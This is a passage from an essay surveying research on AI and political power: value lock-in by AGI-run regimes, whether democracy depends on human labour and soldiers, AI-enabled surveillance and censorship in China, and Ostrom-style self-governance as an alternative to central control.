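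The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way to do the same search without exposing everyone else. Each phone company encrypts its list, and several agencies, such as the police and a court, then add their own layers of encryption with separate secret keys. A phone number produces the same final code whichever list it came from, so the agencies can find codes that appear on several lists without knowing whose they are. Together they then decrypt only those codes. Any agency can stop the process by refusing to use its key.

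This would have protected nearly all of the 150,000 phone owners. But the same method could find everyone who had attended three opposition rallies. The encryption limits what each search reveals, but the keyholders must decide which searches to allow, so separate keys offer little protection if all the keyholders answer to the same ruler.

Comparing lists of phone numbers is also much easier than recognizing an unfamiliar weapon while someone is building it. An inspector looking for a new kind of biological attack may not know what information to ask for. Structured transparency is therefore more promising for narrow checks, such as whether a DNA order contains part of a known dangerous virus, than for a general search for harmful plans.

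In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial", with very strong guarantees that it would preserve people's freedoms while stopping catastrophes. He is surprised that Apple, Google and the National Security Agency have done relatively little harm to individuals, given how much they know. This is encouraging, but these organizations face courts, journalists and, in the companies' case, competitors, while a world government might not face such checks.

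### Could AI make a regime permanent?

The expected-loss comparison depends heavily on how long a tyranny would last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a regime's values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It does not predict that anyone will do so.

A regime would first need to preserve an exact record of its values. People forget and reinterpret their founders' wishes, but computers can keep identical copies and use intact copies to repair damaged ones. As an invented example, suppose a regime keeps ten copies, each with a 1 percent chance of damage in any year, and repairs them every year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 100 billion billion, and the total chance over a trillion years is about 1 in 100 million. However, a war or a software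 flaw could destroy them all at once.

The regime would also need something to apply those values to new situations. AGI systems could do this, and the regime could compare them with stored originals to check that their goals had not changed. A later essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, compares this to letting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton decide what the US Constitution means. The argument assumes that engineers can give AGI the intended values, and if they fail, the regime might preserve their mistakes.

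Finnveden and colleagues consider what has made past institutions unstable, including foreign intervention, aging and death, and social change. AGI would largely solve Caplan's problem of succession, because software need not grow old or hand power to a successor who doubts the regime's ideology. Foreign rivals would remain a problem unless most of the world's economic and military powers supported the new institution, or one of them defeated the rest. This condition is demanding, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* acknowledges that no totalitarian state has come close to meeting it.

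A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several powers each created a permanent AI institution with different values. The outcome is less clear in that case. They might fight until one was left, or agree on borders and enforce them forever. Such an agreement would keep the world multipolar, but that would help people only if they could move to an institution that protected their freedom.

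A permanent institution could also protect freedom, for example by enforcing a bill of rights that no later government could repeal. People might object that a bill written in 1789 could have protected slavery along with free speech, and no later generation could have corrected it. Allowing amendments would fix that, but would also give a future tyrant a legal way to remove the protections.

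## Does democracy depend on human labour and soldiers? (2000 to 2026)

A regime that enforced its values with AI would need very few people to cooperate with it. Until now, rulers have needed many people to work, pay taxes and fight, and people have used that need to demand rights. Many researchers think rulers' dependence on their people helped produce modern democracy. If machines could do the work and the fighting, governments might have much less reason to share power. How worrying this is depends on why democracies arose, which researchers still dispute, and on whether the same causes sustain them today.

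### Why an elite would give away the vote

A poor majority can use the vote to tax the rich, so it is odd that any ruling elite ever extended it to poor people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites did so to prevent revolutions, because the poor would not have believed any other offer.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which commoners get 30. A successful revolt would permanently destroy half the economy and give commoners the other half, or 50 a year. To keep the peace, the elite must therefore give them 20 more every year.

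Commoners can't rely on the elite's promise to pay them, because they can revolt only at certain times, perhaps during a recession or after a lost war, and once the danger passes the elite has no reason to keep its promise. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, then to average 20 a year the elite would have to pay 200 in each dangerous year, twice what the country produces. Commoners can work this out, so they revolt while they have the chance. The vote solves the problem by letting them set taxes in the quiet years too. The elite has reason to grant it, even though it loses a lot of money, because it would lose everything in a revolt.

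A constant threat of revolt can make democracy less likely. If commoners could revolt in four years out of five, the elite could pay them 25 in each of those years, an average of 20 a year, and keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why imperial Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

In the model, a revolt always succeeds if people attempt it. Suppose instead that automated policing cuts the chance of success to 10 percent, and that failed rebels lose everything. A revolt is then worth 5 on average, less than the 30 commoners already have, so the elite need not offer them anything. Much less effective policing would also be enough, because a revolt stops being worthwhile once its chance of success falls below 60 percent.

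Much depends on whether the police can find and punish the people who took part. If failed rebels could go home and keep their 30, a revolt with a 10 percent chance of success would be worth 32 on average, and still just worth trying. If they couldn't, the elite could cut the 30 almost to 5 without provoking a revolt, unless it still needed the commoners' work.

### Did elites really fear revolution?

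British history gives this theory some support. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Lord John Russell tried to extend the vote further in the calmer 1850s, but Parliament saw no need. It did extend the vote in 1867, after a recession and riots in Hyde Park.

The 1832 reform fits the model poorly. In the model, extending the vote works as a promise to the poor only if it makes them the majority, but the reform raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Grey's reform looks more like an attempt to win over the middle class before they sided with the poor.

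Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on twelve western European countries between 1820 and 1938. Riots at home are a poor measure of the threat of revolution, because whatever causes the riots might also cause the reform. So they counted revolutions in other countries, which would frighten a government that had not caused them. In Denmark, for example, King Frederick VII accepted a constitution in 1848 after news arrived of the revolutions in France and Germany.

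After allowing for income, schooling, city growth, war and reforms in neighboring countries, one more revolution somewhere in Europe raised the share of people who could vote by just under 2 percentage points in the short run and about 33 points in the long run. However, most of Europe heard about the same revolutions in the same year, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear from that of anything else spreading across the continent at the time. News from Paris might have encouraged Danish reformers as much as it frightened the king.

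In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel reviews this literature and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO air support to remove Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

This is good evidence against relying on private guns to protect democracy, but weaker evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because people can threaten a government without guns. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Industrial workers' movements were very robustly linked to democratization, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Peasant revolts rarely led to democratic reform, according to a summary from the Oslo peace research institute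 PRIO. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, Kadivar and Ketchley found that riots by civilians without firearms were associated with political liberalization in 103 nondemocracies between 1990 and 2004.

Industrial workers can stop the factories and trains that a government depends on, and they live close together in cities. Peasants have neither advantage, though they have often been willing to fight. If this explains the pattern, automation would weaken people's position against the government even if it did not strengthen the police.

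### Soldiers, skilled workers and mobile wealth

Governments have also needed people to fight foreign enemies. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, looked at countries in which some men still could not vote, from 1817 to about 2000. Their sample covers 1,371 country-years (one country in one year), in which governments extended the male vote 47 times. After controlling for income, inequality and several other factors, they estimated these chances of an extension in any one year:

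| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| **No conscription** | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| **Conscription** | 2.3% | 11.9% |

At these rates, a country with conscription would have about a 40 percent chance of an extension during a four-year war, compared with about 6 percent for a country without it. The wartime figure must rest on few cases, since there were only 47 extensions altogether.

Governments more likely extended the vote to reward conscripts than out of fear of what armed men would do when they came home. The extensions came in wartime, when soldiers were risking their lives, and conscription did not make a transition to democracy more likely just after a war. Conscription also had no link to votes for women, whom governments rarely drafted.

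But Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and democratization beyond the right to vote. In 1871 Germany let all men over 25 vote for a parliament that could not choose the government's ministers. Conscription also did not protect existing democracies. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

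The political scientist Carles Boix, in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), puts more weight on the kind of workers employers needed. Early factories replaced artisans with unskilled labor, and the share of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910. Wages were low, inequality was high, and the rich had much to fear from universal suffrage. Electric motors and assembly lines then created demand for workers who could read instructions and repair machines. Average pay in the American car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924, although prices roughly doubled over that period. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to fear from democracy.

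In Boix's data for 1900 to 2017, democracy is more common in richer and more equal countries, and inequality matters less as countries get richer. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that the demand for skills was the cause. Von Knebel points out a gap in the reasoning. Educating the workforce may have been good for industrialists as a group, but each factory owner would have had to wait decades for a small share of the benefit, so owners who wanted schools faced a coordination failure.

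Wealth that owners can move abroad may also help democracy. Investors can move their money to escape a new tax, unlike landowners, who can't move their land. Voters can therefore take less from investors, so investors have less reason to oppose elections. Freeman and Quinn (2012), in *The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered*, argue that elites who hold assets in many countries have less to lose from democracy at home and are less able to organize against it.

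This conflicts with part of Acemoglu and Robinson's argument. Suppose that in the worked example voters can collect at most 15 before the rich move their money abroad. The elite then has less to fear from democracy, but the vote gives commoners only 45, while a revolt would give them 50, so granting the vote would not prevent a revolution. It could if the rich also moved their money abroad to escape a revolt, leaving commoners with only 40.

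### Why democracies last

The causes that preserve democracies may differ from those that created them. Britain and the United States have stayed democratic for half a century without conscription. This suggests that democracy can survive the end of mass armies, but it is weaker evidence that democracy could survive armies of machines, because volunteer soldiers can still refuse to fire on a crowd.

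Acemoglu and Robinson's original model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. But the French parliament took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, two years after universal male suffrage was introduced. Their later paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), allows for coups. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the elite a reason to overthrow it, and very unequal societies may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. In the worked example, an elite that had given commoners 20 a year to prevent a revolt could save that 20 by abolishing elections once revolts had become hopeless.

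Von Knebel names three advantages that may have helped democracies survive: their economies may grow faster, they tend to win the wars they fight, and they handle information better than dictatorships. The first two are uncertain, because studies disagree about whether democracies innovate more, and democracies may win wars partly by choosing them more carefully. Von Knebel thinks AI is most likely to remove the third, because it could help a central government process the kind of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

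Wealth has the best record of predicting whether a democracy survives. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), Boix counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half were in countries with an average income below $2,500 a year, and none was in a country above $10,000. Boix's explanation is that the rich resist taxes less fiercely in a wealthy country, because an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. The count ends before the 2010s, when the government of Hungary, where average income was well above $10,000, weakened the country's courts and independent press.

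A more serious reason not to rely on this record is that nearly all the rich democracies in it got rich through their citizens' work. The main exceptions to the link between wealth and democracy are oil exporters, whose governments can fund themselves from oil and need little from their citizens. A country whose economy ran on machines might also be rich without being democratic, for the same reason.

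### Garfinkel's case for pessimism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2021 that democracy would probably decline over the coming centuries. Part of the argument uses a base rate, an estimate from how often something has happened before. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and almost all were dictatorships until the last two hundred years. Other trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including witch-hunting in early modern Europe and democracy in ancient Greece. On certain assumptions, Garfinkel gave about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies in a thousand years.

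The rest of the argument is that if machines did all the work and fighting, strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and automated forces could put down protests. The rich would also have more to lose from elections. Most people might live on welfare while a few lived on investments, so voters would want to redistribute a great deal, and could do it without disrupting production. Public schools would no longer pay for themselves by giving employers better workers.

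One reader objected that Garfinkel had given examples of reversed trends without showing how common reversals are. If 1,000 trends had lasted two centuries and 50 of them had then reversed, examples would be easy to find, but any given trend would still have a 95 percent chance of continuing. Garfinkel agreed that someone should try to count, perhaps by listing the trends that historians mention for a few well-documented periods. That count could still mislead, because historians may never have recorded many short-lived trends.

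The base rate is also weak evidence about how long democracy lasts in industrial societies, because societies were agricultural for almost all of those 5,000 years. It becomes more relevant if automation makes ordinary people as weak as peasants once were, but that still has to be shown in the second half of the argument. The case for pessimism therefore depends mostly on automation. Garfinkel was thinking in centuries, but Boix cites surveys in which AI experts gave even odds that machines would make human labor redundant at some point between 2040 and the early 2060s, and many forecasts have since moved earlier.

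### Can voters act in time?

Boix is more hopeful about rich democracies, at least if automation is only partial. If AI replaces everyone except highly skilled workers, inequality rises, but the losers can still vote, so politicians who want to keep their jobs have to offer them something, such as retraining or higher taxes on the winners. Boix calls this re-equilibration, and it works only if the change is not too sudden and politicians still answer to voters. The second condition was already in some doubt in the United States, where the richest 0.01 percent of households supplied 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012.

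Boix expects poorer countries to do worse. Many of them industrialized by offering cheap labor to foreign companies. If robots do that work, the companies may move their factories closer to customers in rich countries. The poorer countries could then lose jobs and tax revenue just when they need money to support the unemployed. A dictatorship has even less reason to help them, unless its rulers also lose out.

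Full automation is a harder case for Boix's argument. The conflict would then be between the owners of machines and everyone else, and Boix accepts that a government might one day have a completely "robotized" police force. Voters could still reach a solution through elections if they acted early enough. Boix proposes, among other measures, giving every child a fixed amount of capital at birth, funded by a tax on robots, and letting them spend only the income from it as adults. People would then have an income that did not depend on their work, but they would still need courts and police willing to protect their capital from a government that wanted to take it back.

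Boix and von Knebel also disagree about what kind of wealth AI is. Boix expects it to be mobile, because people can use digital know-how almost anywhere, and thinks this would make its owners less afraid of democracy. Von Knebel warns that data and computing power could be more like oil. Both may be partly right, since a company can copy software to another country in minutes but can't move a data center and its power supply that quickly.

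Von Knebel considers two routes from automation to dictatorship most plausible. In the economic one, inequality rises, the rich fight harder against redistribution, and their success makes inequality worse. In the military one, governments stop needing citizens as soldiers and find it cheaper to suppress them. Cheap armed drones could counter the military route by letting citizens threaten their rulers again. But they would give terrorists the same ability, which could strengthen the case for the kind of surveillance Bostrom described. Von Knebel acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data, so all these forecasts rest on small samples.

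### The vote and personal liberty

People can use bargaining power to win the vote without becoming freer in other ways. A majority could vote to give itself a generous income and also to let the police read a minority's messages. Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes taxes and payments, but not courts, warrants or free speech.

The wartime bargain of votes for military service made Britain much more democratic, but it also greatly restricted individual liberty. Britain began conscripting men in 1916 and gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, in a law that also barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

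Automated armies could spare people from conscription, which would be a gain in freedom on Berlin's definition. But the same people might be less free than before by Pettit's test, because a government that needed neither their labor nor their service could interfere with them and lose little by it, even if it chose to leave them alone.

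## Do AI tools make autocracies stronger competitors? (2018 to 2026)

Von Knebel's worry that AI could cancel democracies' advantage in handling information was already common in 2018. That year the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that twentieth-century dictatorships had suffered from collecting all their information in one place, because nobody there could process it fast enough, and that AI might turn this practice into a strength. Nicholas Wright, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, expected AI to offer autocracies "a plausible alternative to liberal democracy" (quoted by the economist Lionel Page in *AI and democracy*, 2026), allowing a large autocracy to grow rich without giving up control.

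The claim that AI tools make autocracies stronger competitors combines three claims, that AI makes repression cheaper, that it improves central planning, and that autocracies can innovate as fast as open societies. If only the first is true, AI helps autocrats stay in power but doesn't strengthen their countries against other states. Freer states would fall behind only if autocracies also matched or beat them in producing wealth and technology.

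### Cheaper repression

There is fairly good evidence that AI makes repression cheaper, though most of it concerns facial recognition in China. Older methods needed many people. Page notes that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end, or roughly one employee or informant for every 57 inhabitants. AI could in principle watch every citizen at a fraction of the cost.

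In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether such tools reduce unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 incidents in China between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below the province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

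Fast-growing cities might have more unrest and more police software purchases without one causing the other. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on a given day but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software months later. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for the best predictors of unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather-driven unrest also led to more purchases, with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

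Finding out whether the software worked was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how much protest-friendly weather raised unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. Having both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by half or more, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

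Unlike the weather, the amount of AI in each prefecture was not random, so prefectures with a lot of AI might have been better at preventing unrest for other reasons. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect, which makes that explanation less likely. The main estimate is only moderately precise, since chance alone would produce one this large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott.

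Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which suggests that AI saved labor. But the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, says it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's total spending on domestic security. Total spending may not fall if the government responds to cheaper surveillance by doing more of it. A Taiwanese estimate put China's domestic security spending in 2019 at 1,332 billion yuan, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion.

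Protest in China has also continued to grow, according to China Dissent Monitor figures cited in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier result, because protest might have grown faster without the surveillance. But people still protest over unpaid wages and seized land, even though China is one of the most closely watched countries in the world.

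### Errors and missing data

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that rulers who use prediction software cannot escape a trade-off between missing opponents and flagging innocent people. Someone must decide how suspicious a person has to look before the police act. Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 protest organizers. A cautious setting might miss 600 of them and flag 1,000 innocent people. A more sensitive one might miss only 100 organizers but flag 50,000 innocent people, whose families and friends would then have a reason to hate the government.

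The choice is harder because real threats are rare, citizens wear masks or talk in code, and local officials manipulate the numbers by which Beijing judges them. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to tighten controls, meet a backlash, loosen them and later tighten them again. Their example is China's zero-COVID policy, which the government largely abandoned in December 2022 after protesters held up blank sheets of paper. The example is weak because people were angry about lockdowns and would have been even if the software had never made a mistake.

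Better software can also reduce both errors at once. If a new system found 900 organizers and flagged only 1,000 innocent people, the rulers would still face a choice, but a much easier one. A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can use the sensitive setting. China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang suggests some governments will do this, at least to a minority.

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that such systems also face an "authoritarian data problem", because repression leaves them with few examples of criticism to learn from. Suppose 1,000 people would criticize the government online if they felt safe. Fear silences 900 of them, and 80 of the rest use puns that the censors don't recognize. The software then has only 20 clear examples to learn from. In a crisis, thousands of people may start speaking openly,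 often in words missing from its training data.

Yang tested this with an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), censorship software was less accurate where there had been more repression, and its accuracy fell further in crises. More data from the same censored sources did not easily solve the problem.

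Yang and Roberts warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that text from democracies can improve the AI that autocracies use for repression. Law thinks the benefit is limited, because Chinese users' coded language has little in common with posts on Western platforms. Law therefore advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that they don't give censors examples of coded speech.

The data problem is much less serious for facial recognition. Cameras can still record the faces of people who are afraid to write what they think, and more cameras produce more data. This may be why police AI seems to work in China while censors still need human reviewers to judge ambiguous posts. Large language models may also weaken Yang's argument. They learn from text written all over the world and can follow a written description of what to delete, so they should need fewer examples of banned posts.

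Surveillance can frighten people even when it works badly. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, an article about this research, describes a "panopticon bluff", in which a government benefits because citizens believe its software sees everything. Anastasopoulos wants activists to expose the bluff. Exposing it could make people less afraid, but it could also lead some to underestimate the software and end up in prison.

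### Officials who refuse orders

Rulers also need information about their own staff. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they do or think. AI can combine records once kept in separate systems, which helps a leader find and punish many disloyal officials.

Small changes in each official's behavior can have a large combined effect. If an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, and each has a 20 percent chance of quietly blocking it, the order gets through about 11 percent of the time. If monitoring reduces each official's chance of blocking it to 2 percent, the order gets through about 82 percent of the time.

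Nagawa wants stronger legal protection for officials. But a leader who controls parliament could repeal it, and officials can use their independence to obstruct an elected government as well as a tyrant. Some monitoring is also useful because it catches corruption.

In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) is more optimistic because rulers still need people to act on what the software finds, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. In Leipzig on October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government. The Stasi had watched the opposition for years, but the security forces let the march go ahead. Monitoring works best against officials who resist one at a time. If a whole police force refuses an order together, the ruler may be able to identify every officer but have nobody to arrest them.

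### Selling surveillance abroad

Other governments can buy these tools without developing them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the seller in 250 of them and the United States in 215. The two countries differed more in whom they sold to. These are the average numbers of deals per buying country, among the world's 100 largest economies:

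| | Deals with China | Deals with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong democracies** | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| **Weak democracies and autocracies** | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies tend to be richer, which could explain part of the difference. Beraja and colleagues controlled for the size of each economy and its distance from the seller, and used trade in other advanced technologies as a comparison. They found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a strong democracy, but found no such pattern in American sales.

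Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, while strong democracies did not. The increase did not extend to other advanced technologies. The purchases coincided with less fair elections, but this doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a leader who is already harassing the opposition may also want cameras. The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, so they may leave out secret deals.

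Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies. China spent decades building a network of neighborhood committees, local officials and police, and other governments can now buy part of that capacity ready-made. But if Lian is right about enforcers, the cameras will achieve less in a country without such a network. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared six AI systems and found features that enable repression in democracies as well as autocracies.

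### AI in citizens' hands

Page also describes how AI could help citizens watch their rulers. In Brazil in 2016, activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds. AI could also compare a politician's promises with their earlier statements in seconds. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to investigate political questions made participants better at telling true claims from false ones. An ordinary internet search helped about as much, so AI may add little where people can already search freely.

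Page's hopeful scenario requires AI that serves its user and a market in which no company has much influence over what people read. The political scientist Rory Truex reports that some optimists think chatbots could undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor. But a government can influence a chatbot without controlling the company that makes it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, Amed and Knockel (2025) warn that models trained on censored text are more likely to agree with the state.

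Fortune (2026) reports an audit that used 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. American models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favorably in the local language than in English. This is probably because censors and state media shape much of the text in the local language. Censorship can therefore leave a government with poor data about its critics while also leading foreign chatbots to describe it more favorably.

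### Better central planning

There is much less evidence on whether AI improves central planning. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024), a paper from the American think tank RAND, asks whether the coming era will suit closed, centrally planned systems or open, market-based ones. It describes its method as informed judgment.

Faster computers solve only part of the planner's problem, because officials may send false reports. During China's Great Leap Forward in the late 1950s, local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. The government took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. Using AI to process the figures faster would not have corrected them. AI might have exposed the false reports, for example by comparing them with satellite images of the fields, but officials would still have had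 to be willing to risk telling the leadership.

China's recent growth is not good evidence for planning either, because the boom followed the Communist Party's 1984 decision to embrace markets and private business (Bequelin 2026, *Shooting the Suns*). The planning part of the 2018 claim therefore remains a conjecture.

### Innovation

In facial recognition, repression seems to have helped innovation. *AI-tocracy* tracked companies that won their first government contract from police in places with recent unrest. Within two years, they had produced about 10 more software products than expected (49 percent more), about half of them for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts. Police contracts gave them money and access to huge amounts of surveillance video that they could use to train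 other products.

Beraja and colleagues also compared these companies with others whose first contracts, in places with similar levels of unrest, came from public bodies such as hospitals and banks. The police contractors again produced about 10 more products. When they adjusted for company and contract size, the difference fell to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues think this adjustment removes part of the real effect, because contracts help companies partly by providing money. The number of products is also a poor measure of their importance, and most were small advances.

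The result may not apply to the whole economy. *AI-tocracy* gives Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany as earlier examples of innovation in fields that autocratic rulers valued. The Soviet Union put the first person in space while its citizens queued for basic goods. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation.

Language models are a harder test for a closed society, because they need a lot of text and the government cares what they write. Chinese developers must register their systems with the authorities and keep them from producing forbidden political content. Yet in late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. If censorship severely damaged AI research, the gap should be much larger.

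The gap alone is not enough to measure how much damage censorship has done. American export controls have held Chinese developers back by limiting their supply of advanced chips, while published research and the outputs of American models help them catch up. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind, and would be twelve months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If the chip controls account for nine of those twelve months, everything else, including censorship, accounts for three. If the controls account for only three, everything else accounts for nine.

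China is also less closed than the 2018 claim might suggest. Bequelin describes how personal freedom grew along with the private economy, even though the party kept strict control of the media and banned independent political organizing. Chinese companies compete hard with one another, and their researchers read foreign work. Their success shows that a country can come close to the best AI in the world without political freedom, but not that it could do so without private companies or foreign ideas.

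Kant argued that a ruler who restricted civil freedom would lose strength against other states. A delay of a few months may weaken China in this way, but it gives the country's leaders little reason to loosen their control.

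## Proposals to protect freedom without central control (2022 to 2026)

Most remedies for destructive competition give an authority power over the competitors, who must then trust it. Between 2022 and 2026, several writers looked for alternatives. Some wanted rivals to watch one another, or defense to become so easy that nobody would need a protector. Others hoped AI would make private bargaining easy enough to replace many laws. The best evidence that people can restrain themselves without a ruler comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's earlier studies of shared fisheries, pastures and water supplies.

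### Alanya's fishing lottery

*Reflections on the Commons*, the opening chapter of Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), describes the inshore fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's south coast. About 100 people fished there, and by the early 1970s they were fighting, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years working out rules. Every September, the fishers list the usable sites, spaced so that one boat's nets don't block the next boat's fish, and draw lots for them. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, so everyone gets a turn at the best places as the fish migrate.

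Cheating is easy to detect. A fisher who takes a good site out of turn will meet the fisher assigned to it, and the others will side with the assigned fisher because they want the same protection when they are assigned good sites. They settle most disputes at the local coffeehouse. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* adds that the penalties include social pressure, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence.

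Kaivanto (2018) used game theory to work out when a lottery like this enforces itself. Suppose a good site yields 10 and a poor one 6, and two boats at the same site split the catch. A fisher who draws the poor site gets 6 by fishing there and only 5 by cheating and going to the good site, so the lottery needs no penalty. If the good site yields 14, cheating brings in 7, and the fishers need a penalty worth more than 1.

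Officials in Ankara could hardly have designed this system, because only people who fished there knew where the sites were and how nets at one affected another. Ostrom thought governments often made things worse by ignoring such knowledge. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compared 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. Fields at the far end of the farmers' canals grew the equivalent of 2.4 full seasons of crops a year, compared with 1.8 for the government's canals, even though the farmers had built with mud, stone and trees and the government with concrete and steel.

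Government did play a background role in Alanya. Turkish law let cooperatives manage "local arrangements", and the fishers left a signed copy of each year's list with the mayor and the police. Self-government also doesn't guarantee that each member is free, because a fisher whom the others shun has no judge at the coffeehouse to appeal to.

### Could rival states do the same?

Some of the conditions that helped in Alanya are missing between states:

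| In Alanya | Between rival states |
|---|---|
| The fishers see cheating the same morning | A secret search program can run for years |
| The fishers themselves lose if the system fails | A government that drops a legal protection mostly harms its citizens |
| About 100 people, many of whom know one another | About 200 governments, though only a few may matter in a given race |
| The mayor and police accept the agreement, though it isn't legally binding | No authority stands above the parties |
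| The fishers had ten years for trial and error | A technology race may be over sooner |

Ostrom and her co-authors were cautious about applying local lessons to the whole world. Treaties bind only the states that agree to them, so a government can demand special privileges before it joins. Local institutions can rarely cope with war. People who ruined a pasture could once move to another, but they would have nowhere to go after a mistake that affected the whole world.

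*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) examined whether the eight principles Ostrom had found in successful local systems could work for global resources and risky new technologies. Most could, including penalties that grow with the offense and cheap ways to settle disputes. But Stern thought monitors would have to be independent of the biggest users, who have the best information and the strongest reasons to underreport. Publicity can also help enforce rules, because even a multinational company may follow costly ones to protect its reputation with customers and investors.

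*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* is more hopeful, arguing that the logic of cooperation is basically the same for villagers and for states. That seems right when a few governments can easily watch one another, but it is less encouraging when they can't. Illegal and unreported fishing, for example, remains a serious problem on the high seas, according to the Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas*. Ostrom's approach therefore seems much better suited to an agreement about something visible, such as large data centers, than to a promise not to read citizens' messages.

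### Guardians who watch one another

*Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposes using technology to make cheating visible. Its ideal is a world where people deal with one another only by consent, and software makes agreements easy to reach and hard to break.

*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute, describes two dangers. One is that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. The other is the world government that people might create to stop them. Such a government would attract people who wanted to abuse its power, and outsiders could blackmail even well-meaning leaders. If one of many powers destroyed itself, the others could survive, but the chapter repeats Robin Hanson's warning that a single ruling power that destroyed itself could take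 civilization with it.

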